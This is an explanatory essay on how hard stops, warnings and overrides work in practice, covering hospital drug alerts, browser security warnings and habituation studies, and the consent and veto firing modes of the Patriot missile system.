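*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a much stronger alert that the same research group also tested, for orders combining warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some prescribed the pair anyway. The new pop-up blocked the order and labeled the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

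Clinicians could get past the alert by telephoning the pharmacy or by entering on the screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because of these two exceptions. Clinicians used the on-screen reason for only seven alerts.

Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to the block or to the existing telephone calls. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way in 57.2 percent of cases (111 of 194) with the block, compared with 13.5 percent (20 of 148) in the control group, where the software recorded the order but showed no alert. The adjusted odds of reordering were 88 percent lower with the block.

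Some of that gap may come from the way it was measured. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after the order and talked the clinician out of it, that would not have counted as a success for the control group. The 194 alerts also came from only 55 clinicians, who met the block about three and a half times each. The block was most effective in its first three months and became steadily less effective after that, although the two groups still differed at the end. Even so, the difference is very large compared with the result for the compulsory answer.

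The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. Monthly checks had found four patients in the block group whose treatment went wrong. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one who was critically ill did not get the right preventive dose. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. In the patients' charts, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the same board had doubted whether it was ethical to withhold the block from the control group.

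David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital judged in an editorial that patients who needed the antibiotic faced a greater risk from waiting for it than from the drug interaction, according to the International Business Times summary, *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The antibiotic is the best drug available for some serious infections.

### What a hard stop costs

The alert fired for 52 patients in the block group, so the four delays affected one patient in thirteen. The benefit is harder to estimate because the published results are given per alert, not per patient. The difference between the groups was about 44 percentage points. If the block spared the same share of patients as of alerts, about 23 of the 52 patients avoided the combination because of it. On those figures, the block did more good than harm only if an average delay was less than about six times as bad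 as an average course of both drugs together (23 ÷ 4 ≈ 6).

Nobody knows whether it was. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of the patients who received both drugs and count how many bled. The ratio of six is also very rough because it is based on only four delays. But the calculation identifies what a designer needs to know before installing a hard stop: how many wrong actions it will prevent, how many right ones it will delay, and how harmful those wrong actions and delays are.

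The harm from blocking a needed order varies a great deal. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a hard stop on unnecessary tests for a bowel infection. The hard stop reduced testing, and the hospital recorded no adverse events from delayed tests. Most inpatients with diarrhoea do not have the infection, and a late test will usually do less harm than a missing antibiotic. Strom would reserve hard stops for orders with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

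For everything in between, the harm a hard stop does depends on the exception route. Strom thought the Philadelphia delays probably happened because clinicians were distracted while prescribing and never telephoned the pharmacy. The block was a fail-safe default, but the delay it caused was dangerous for a patient with an infection, and the only protection against that delay was a busy doctor remembering to call.

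A safer block would turn the refused order into a request. The doctor would type a one-line reason, and the software would send the request to a named pharmacist with a deadline that depended on the drug. If the pharmacist did not answer in time, the request would go to a second one. In an emergency, the doctor could release a first dose at once under his or her own name, and the pharmacist would review it within the hour. This would keep a second person in the decision without making treatment depend on a telephone call. Neither of Strom's trials tested such a route, so we can only guess how much of the 57 percent it would preserve.

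In 2010, Penn Medicine, the university's health system, announced that its hospitals would go back to having a pharmacist call any prescriber who ordered both drugs. This makes the pharmacist, who is less likely to forget, responsible for following up. But the same arrangement had produced the 13.5 percent result, and about 300 patients a year were still receiving both drugs, some of them for good reasons.

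### Hard stops in other hospitals

In 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, using the strict definition. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them directly. In the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, both kinds worked better than no alert, and neither outperformed the other.

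Hard stops changed what clinicians did more effectively than warnings in three of the four studies, which is a weak basis for a general rule. None of the studies compared rates of adverse events, so they don't show whether hard stops leave patients better off, which was the central problem in Philadelphia.

Powers and colleagues also found clinicians working around the blocks. In one hospital, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, and some stopped using the template. In another, researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. When a hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, many doctors completed the form the fastest way they could, even if that left contradictory entries in the record. These silent bypasses are worse than an ordinary override because the next doctor may rely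 on the false entry. Hospitals that involved staff in the design and responded quickly to complaints reported better acceptance, and one attributed acceptance to how rarely it used hard stops.

Most of the evidence that alerts in general improve prescribing comes from non-randomized studies, which found improvement more often than randomized trials did. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 of 69 studies found better prescribing. These included 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies and 8 of the 13 randomized trials. Forty of the non-randomized studies did not account for seasonal changes in prescribing. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement.

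The near-block on warfarin is one of the eight successful randomized trials in that count because it changed prescribing, but the total doesn't show that an ethics board shut the trial down. Alerts also seem to do worse when they are meant to stop doctors from doing something unnecessary. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of primary care, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of such alerts.

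### The number already in the box

A hospital can also influence prescriptions without an alert, through the default values on the order form. In the emergency department of a Memphis trauma centre, prescriptions for oxycodone with acetaminophen, an opioid painkiller, defaulted to 20 tablets. On 1 March 2018 the hospital removed the default, so prescribers had to enter a number.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared the four months before the defaults were removed with the four months after. The average fell 15 percent, from 18.16 tablets per prescription (1,314 prescriptions) to 15.35 (1,154 prescriptions), and the median fell from 20 to 12. The old form had let doctors prescribe an amount without deciding on one, and the change ended that without forbidding 20 tablets or adding a warning.

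The study had no control group, and both the state and the country were paying more attention to opioid prescribing at the time, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. Lord and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which removing a pre-filled quantity had little effect, and suggest this may be partly because the default in those studies was lower, at 15 tablets. At the Memphis hospital, emergency doctors and senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, but surgical residents hardly changed theirs. Lord and colleagues think the residents were more likely to be prescribing the old default of 20 tablets out of habit than because it suited their patients, since senior surgeons treating similar patients did cut back.

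A large trial in New York suggests that such results can't be expected everywhere. NYU Langone Health tried to reduce overly aggressive diabetes treatment in patients aged 75 and over, whose blood sugar can fall dangerously low. It used six tools in the record system, including alerts and a drug list with the preferred option at the top. A pilot in two clinics raised agreement with the guideline by about five percentage points, but the full randomized trial found no significant difference at 6, 12 or 18 months. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examines why the tools failed.

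Clinicians commented on 764 of 66,634 alerts, or about 1 percent. In 308 comments they disagreed with the guideline, in 203 they objected that the alert did not fit their work (for example, because another doctor managed the patient's diabetes), and in 69 they cited the patient's preferences. When several alerts fired in the same visit, the odds that a clinician acted on the diabetes alert were 32 percent lower. Because so few alerts drew comments and the trial ran during the pandemic, these explanations are suggestive at best.

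The two projects required doctors to do different things, which may explain the different results. In Memphis the doctor was writing a new prescription and had to enter a number in an empty box. In New York the nudges worked against an existing prescription, which stayed in place by default if the doctor ignored the alert.

### The override at Vanderbilt

The Philadelphia block made exceptions too slow, whereas at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville a nurse could make an exception quickly and alone. Wards keep many drugs in locked, computer-controlled cabinets, and a nurse can normally take out only what a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An override lets the nurse take other drugs without that approval in emergencies that can't wait for a pharmacist, such as when a patient stops breathing.

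On 26 December 2017, a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed to calm Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, for a scan. Federal inspectors later found that the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the drug cabinet and did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed the same two letters and took the first result. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and Murphey died the next day.

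Prosecutors stressed the many warnings Vaught had missed, including the words "paralyzing agent" on the cap of the vial. Unlike Versed, vecuronium is also a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught admitted the error but said that overrides were part of daily work. According to Kaiser Health News, she told Tennessee's nursing board that Vanderbilt had instructed nurses to use them to avoid delays while it replaced its records system. She said Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days, and that nurses needed one even for a bag of fluids. A Vanderbilt medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the error. Both accounts may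 be accurate, since staff who have used an override for weeks can easily keep using it after the reason for it has gone.

If nurses override the cabinet for fluids, an override no longer signals anything unusual to the nurse or to whoever reads the log. A hospital could keep immediate access to the few drugs needed in emergencies and require a second person's confirmation for a paralysing drug outside an operating theatre or a resuscitation. It could also treat a rise in overrides as a drug supply problem and fix the supply.

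Vanderbilt submitted a plan of correction after the federal inspection put its Medicare payments at risk. The cabinet makers responded more slowly. Safety specialists wanted cabinets to require at least five letters of a drug's name, so that a nurse typing "VERSE" would never see vecuronium. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added a five-letter search in 2020, but hospitals had to switch it on themselves. Its competitor BD told Kaiser Health News in 2022 that it would make five letters standard later that year.

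## Browser warnings about unsafe websites

The two Philadelphia trials together covered fewer than 1,400 alerts. Browser makers can study millions of warnings, because a browser can report whether each person continued past a warning or left. They can also show a new design to a random sample of users and compare what those users do with what others do.

### What the browser checks

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website's server sends it a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. The browser checks that an authority it trusts has vouched for the certificate, the name matches the address, and the certificate has not expired. An attacker on an airport's Wi-Fi can pretend to be a bank's server, but normally cannot produce a certificate that passes these checks. If a check fails, the browser stops loading the page and shows a warning.

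Some of these warnings signal real attacks. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), mention that Syrian users saw them when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. (SSL is the older name for the encryption behind secure connections.) But the browser shows the same warning when a shop forgets to renew its certificate, a university department issues its own, or a hotel's Wi-Fi login page interrupts the connection. Wanner (2015), in a note also titled *Improving SSL Warnings*, attributes the vast majority of certificate errors to website operators' mistakes and only a very small fraction to attacks.

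To warn people about malware and phishing (fake sites that trick people into giving up passwords), the browser compares the address with a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains, and confirms any match with Google before showing the warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, consider false alarms on this list rare enough to ignore. Dismissing a malware warning is therefore almost always dangerous, unlike dismissing a certificate warning, which is usually harmless.

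### What people did with 25 million warnings

In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded 25,405,944 warnings shown to Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users who shared usage data with the browser makers. They counted only soft stops. The click-through rate in the table is the same as the override rate.

| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
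| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings, whereas clinicians in most hospital studies overrode about half or more of their drug alerts. Earlier laboratory studies had found that most people ignored browser warnings, partly because participants felt safe in a laboratory and wanted to finish the task.

Chrome's certificate warning was the exception. The comparable Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to users of pre-release versions, but the 37-point gap between the two browsers still needs explaining.

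Akhawe and Felt doubted that the number of clicks did much to explain why Chrome users continued past warnings more often than Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but for malware and phishing warnings Chrome required two and Firefox one, and Chrome users still continued more often. About 85 percent of the people who reached Firefox's last confirmation box continued. Most people seem to decide once and then click as often as they have to.

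Another difference was that Firefox by default remembered when a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If a user turns back from one site with a bad certificate and visits another such site nine times, Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50 percent. Chrome shows ten warnings and records 90 percent for the same behaviour. Chrome users may also have stopped reading the warnings because they saw them so often.

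Chrome also removed the option to continue on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, so the study left those warnings out. Warnings without that option made up 20 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1 percent of Firefox's. If Chrome users would always have turned back at these warnings even with the option to continue, counting them would lower the rate at which Chrome users continued from 70.2 percent to about 56 percent (0.8 × 70.2).

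Google later ran a version of Firefox's warning inside Chrome, and the share of people who turned back rose from about 30 percent to 44 percent. Felt and colleagues attribute a third to a half of the difference between the browsers to the design of the warning.

Chrome users also showed signs of habituation. They continued past 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common error, and 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. They dismissed the untrusted-issuer warnings faster, in 1.7 seconds or less about half the time, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the rates may also differ because an expired certificate surprises people when the site used to work.

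### The redesign that people obeyed and did not understand

Felt and colleagues wanted to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Chrome's old, technical warning said the certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new heading was "Your connection is not private", and the text below warned that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The new warning required about a sixth-grade reading level, down from eleventh.

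They also changed the layout. The old warning gave equal prominence to leaving the site and continuing to it. The new one had a bright blue button for leaving, and the link for continuing was plain grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", meaning that the screen shows which choice its designers recommend, even to users who don't read the text.

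A month-long experiment in 2014 tested four versions of the warning on users of pre-release Chrome to separate the effect of the wording from that of the layout. Adherence is the share of warnings after which the user did not continue to the site.

| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

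The new wording raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new layout raised it by another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings. Adherence was still 61 percent several months later, so novelty cannot explain much of the gain.

The new warning text improved understanding only slightly. In short surveys with 7,537 responses, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. Respondents could choose between a malware infection and the correct answer, a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49.2 percent answered correctly, compared with 37.7 percent with the old one, so even the improved result was about what guessing would produce. Asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, only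 18 percent chose bank statements under either text. Most picked "all of the above", which wrongly included documents on their own computer.

Felt and colleagues blame conflicting advice about how to write warnings. Experts recommend text that is short and simple but also specific and complete, and a short paragraph cannot explain who the attacker is, what data is at risk and how likely a false alarm is. Felt and colleagues chose brevity. People did have some sense of the odds, since they rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, whichever browser's text they read.

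A warning design that changes behaviour without improving understanding will make more people turn back whether the warning is right or wrong. Suppose one certificate warning in a thousand marks a real attack, and people turn back equally often from real attacks and false alarms. Over a million warnings, a rise in adherence from 37 to 62 percent turns back 250,000 more people, of whom 250 avoid an attack and 249,750 are kept from a safe site. Nobody knows what share of warnings mark real attacks, and Felt and colleagues could not tell whether people turned back more often during real ones.

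The trade-off may still be worthwhile. Leaving a web page is usually a minor inconvenience, a stolen password can do serious harm, and losing visitors gives a careless site owner a reason to fix the certificate. The same method suits the importer's finance manager less well, because a large blue "reject" button would probably make her reject more payments to honest suppliers as well as to fraudsters. A good review step has to increase the difference between how often people reject bad requests and how often they reject good ones, which adherence alone does not measure.

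### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

Attention to a repeated warning fades quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings, and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

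Vance, Jenkins and colleagues then scanned 15 people over five days for *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the week's decline. Attention again declined less when the warnings varied, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or growing on the screen.

Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what people decide, so the same researchers ran a three-week field test with 102 students, using requests for app permissions instead of browser warnings. The students installed and rated three apps each weekday on their own phones. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked to do one of four things, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many of these apps. Every student had passed a quiz on the rule.

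At the start, students in both groups refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55 percent, and those who saw varying designs refused 76 percent. In a survey afterwards, they still rated the risky permissions as very worrying, so they had not forgotten the danger.

In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7 percent with the fixed design and 1.2 percent with the varying ones. The average student saw about 71 warnings in fifteen weekdays (4.74 a day). With the fixed design, that many warnings would reduce the odds of refusal from about 8 to 1 (a probability of 89 percent) to about 1.2 to 1 (54 percent). A manager who compared one day with the next would hardly notice the change. The varying designs slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and three weeks is too short to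 show whether they would still help after a year.

People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a harmless message about their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any of these messages, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed fourteen messages.

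One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, closely resembled the score messages. The odds that people accepted it were 2.6 times as high after fourteen messages, which corresponds to a rise in acceptance from about 25 to 46 percent. Acceptance of two warnings that looked quite different did not increase in this way, although so few people accepted them at any point that a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Tiredness does not seem to explain the increase, because people reacted to an unexpected picture of a duck as slowly at the end as at the beginning.

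*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. These studies confirmed that habituation spreads from everyday notifications to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different way of responding. Software companies generally want all their dialog boxes to look alike, but this is a poor policy for the few important ones.

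### Making people handle the decisive fact

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that direct attention to the one field the decision depends on. They paid people to review online games, one of which appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight software. The installation box named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. This let the researchers measure whether a design helped people tell a good request from a bad one.

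In a separate experiment, people dismissed the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. After that, an instruction to choose the other answer appeared in a field that had not mattered before. The last column of the table shows how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

| Design | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the change after many repetitions |
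|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Pop-up asking the user to look at the field | 68% | 55% | Not tested |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| User must retype the field | 60% | 32% | 73% |

With the plain dialog box, people installed the fake software almost as often as the genuine software. Yellow highlighting helped a good deal at first, but after many repetitions it worked no better than no highlighting. Designs that made people wait or do something kept most of their effect.

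Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), repeated the habituation experiment and added groups who had seen the box only a few times. When the box had no special design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after heavy repetition. Repetition made no difference with two designs that made people interact with the changing text itself.

People who have to retype a field must look at it, but they may still draw the wrong conclusion. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and still installed the software, 23 could later pick the misspelled name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

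Forcing attention can also slow people down and discourage harmless actions. Retyping was the slowest design, and in a smaller experiment on permission requests it cut approvals of dangerous requests from 51 to 7 percent but also cut approvals of harmless ones from 57 to 23 percent. Only about 30 people saw each retyping version, so these figures are rough. Doubling a wait from five to ten seconds discouraged harmless approvals about as much as dangerous ones. For the importer, these results support having the manager retype a supplier's account number only when it has changed.

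### Removing the option to continue

All these designs let the user proceed. A website can prevent this by sending browsers an instruction called HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). The browser then connects to the site only securely for a period the site chooses, often a year. If the site's certificate fails a check during that time, the browser shows an error page with no option to continue.

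A browser normally receives the instruction during a secure visit, which leaves the first visit exposed. To protect that visit, browser makers include a built-in list of sites that have asked for it. In 2013, Chrome had such a list, as well as a list of the particular certificates that some sites use. These two features produced the 20 percent of certificate warnings that Chrome users could not dismiss.

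HSTS is a hard stop in the strict sense, and it suits sites where false alarms are rare. A bank or an email provider has staff to keep its certificates in order, so a failed certificate check on its site is much more likely to mean an attack than one on a hobbyist's site. Site operators decide whether to turn on HSTS, and they know how well they maintain their certificates.

The operator also suffers much of the harm from a mistake. If a bank lets its certificate expire, it locks out every customer at once and learns of the problem within minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this quick detection as an advantage of fail-safe defaults. In Philadelphia, by contrast, patients bore the delays caused by the hospital's block.

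Users may still look for a way around a block. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants found Firefox's certificate warning so complicated that they asked to switch browsers. Felt and colleagues feared the same reaction to their hidden link, so they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints. They found none from people who could not find the link, but they could not directly count how many people gave up and used another browser.

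### Fewer warnings to ignore

Felt ended a talk on the redesign with a to-do list that began "Warn only when under attack". A browser can get closer to that goal by blocking the dangerous part of a page without asking the user. In 2013, when an ordinary site loaded an advertisement from a listed malware address, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11 and 25 percent from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users disbelieved warnings about well-known sites that had only carried a malicious advertisement.

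Remembering a user's answer also reduces repeated warnings, and Firefox did this more safely than the importer's payment software. A Firefox exception covered one certificate on one site, so a different certificate from an attacker would trigger a new warning. In the payment software, the manager's choice of "don't ask again for this supplier" covered any bank account the supplier might ever appear to have. Firefox users could also untick the box that made an exception permanent, and they did so 21 percent of the time.

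Better certificates remove false alarms for everyone. Untrusted issuers caused 56 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings in 2013, often because a site had made its own certificate. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, began issuing free certificates in 2015 and lets servers renew them automatically, which removes the main reasons for using a home-made certificate or letting one expire. Akhawe and Felt also asked designers to estimate, before releasing a new warning, how often it will appear. The Batman experiment suggests that the estimate should include every routine message that looks like the warning.

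## The Patriot missile system and the choice between consent and veto

A browser warning stays on the screen until the user decides, but the crew of an air defence battery may have less than a minute. When the time runs out, the weapon either fires or holds fire, even if the crew hasn't decided. The two basic designs are consent, where the system acts only if a person approves, and veto, where it acts unless a person stops it in time.

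Consent and veto are two levels on a ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adapts a later version by Sheridan. At level 1 the operator does everything, and at level 4 the computer suggests a single action. Level 5 is consent, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Level 6 is veto, where the operator has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

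Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent, and an operator who always answers promptly might hardly notice which one is in use. Suppose a battery's computer detects a possible missile and has to fire within 20 seconds to hit it.

| What the operator does | Under consent | Under veto |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses after 12 seconds | No launch | No launch |
| Decides to refuse after 25 seconds | No launch | Launch at 20 seconds |
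| Decides to approve after 25 seconds | Too late to hit the missile | Launch at 20 seconds |
| Is still unsure | No launch | Launch at 20 seconds |
| Is absent | No launch | Launch at 20 seconds |

The furniture importer's software, which released any payment after 24 hours without an answer, had turned consent into veto in the same way.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, launchers and control stations that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still try to abort the missile in flight.

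John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the software has more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

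That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because these engagements were too fast and complex for people to direct each step. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and kept using it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

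### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared on the screen. The object seemed to be coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

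The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer an identification query. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado fit them as it came in to land. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft did not answer the query because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The coalition also used a second, unencrypted set of identification codes, but the battery had not loaded it.

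The battery also had little information from outside because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its usual links, not that the weapon fired by itself.

The inquiry's summary does not give the firing mode. It says the crew launched the missile, which sounds like consent, but Hawley's account suggests that batteries were routinely in automatic mode. In either case, the crew believed the symbol, so requiring their approval would probably not have saved the Tornado.

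Accounts also differ on how long the Patriot crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains its figure. The crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hesitating would therefore probably have spared the aircraft if the system needed the crew's consent to fire, but could have allowed the launch if the crew had only a veto.

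### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This improvised interlock turned veto back into something like consent. Its weakness was that returning a launcher to "ready" sounded like preparing to fire, although in automatic mode it was the last human decision before firing.

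On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were over central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. Two Patriot batteries and their battalion's command post all identified an incoming ballistic missile, and one battery concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports the official summary from US Central Command, says the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radars. If so, the matching reports may have shared a cause, much as Citibank's three reviewers shared a wrong belief about the payment screen.

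The tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the battery to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that it was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without any further decision. Hawley believes that there was no ballistic missile, and that the interceptor's seeker locked on to one of the F/A-18s. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

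This account is probably right, but the public evidence does not settle it. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had accompanied the battalion before the invasion, gives much the same version from unnamed sources. In that version, the order to bring the launchers up led to an automated launch of two missiles before the crew could check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Hawley's version is more than hearsay because his team had read documents from the Army's boards of inquiry.

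According to the official summary, as The Washington Post reports it, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts are consistent if investigators counted the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire, which Hawley says it amounted to. Otherwise they disagree about whether anyone chose to shoot. Riggs says the battalion's data recorders were not working, so there may be no electronic record that could show which account is right.

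If Hawley is right, a clearer control might have prevented the launch. The last permission to fire should have a command used for nothing else, and the console should show beside it what the system will do next in its current mode. The system could also return to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher leaves standby. A director who only meant to prepare would then have had to make one more decision before the system could fire.

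A battery about 100 miles farther south received orders to launch after its screen began to show the second F/A-18, flown by White's companion, as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that its officers had more time, waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw 15 supposed missiles at once and lost contact with the command post. They had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system.

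### Why the crews trusted the screen

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified the objects it detected, but the training did not cover this. The warnings continued until the invasion. Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The "ballistic missile" on their screens was a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army did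 not tell the units in Kuwait.

Hawley describes the crews' trust as automation bias and also blames inadequate training. After 1991 the Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in key positions. Crews learned to carry out fixed drills correctly but had little practice judging whether the software was wrong. The Army's own board judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

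Even with better training, crews would still have to monitor a mostly uneventful display, which people do badly. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour.

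The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the wider problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they cannot automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Operators who only watch lose skill because they get little practice. They also need to know what is currently happening, which is harder to track when watching a machine than when doing the work. When something unusual happens, they need more skill than the ordinary job required. Bainbridge concluded that a very reliable automated system may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

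Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If the computer has the job because it decides faster or weighs more information, the person cannot repeat its reasoning in the time available. The person can only judge whether the result looks plausible. A Patriot crew might do this by comparing the target's speed with that of a ballistic missile, a check that Riggs says they could make by pressing one tab.

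These weaknesses affect veto more than consent because a veto requires the operator to notice a mistake and act before the deadline. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. A crew that cannot judge when to use its veto has about as much control as one that learns of the launch afterwards.

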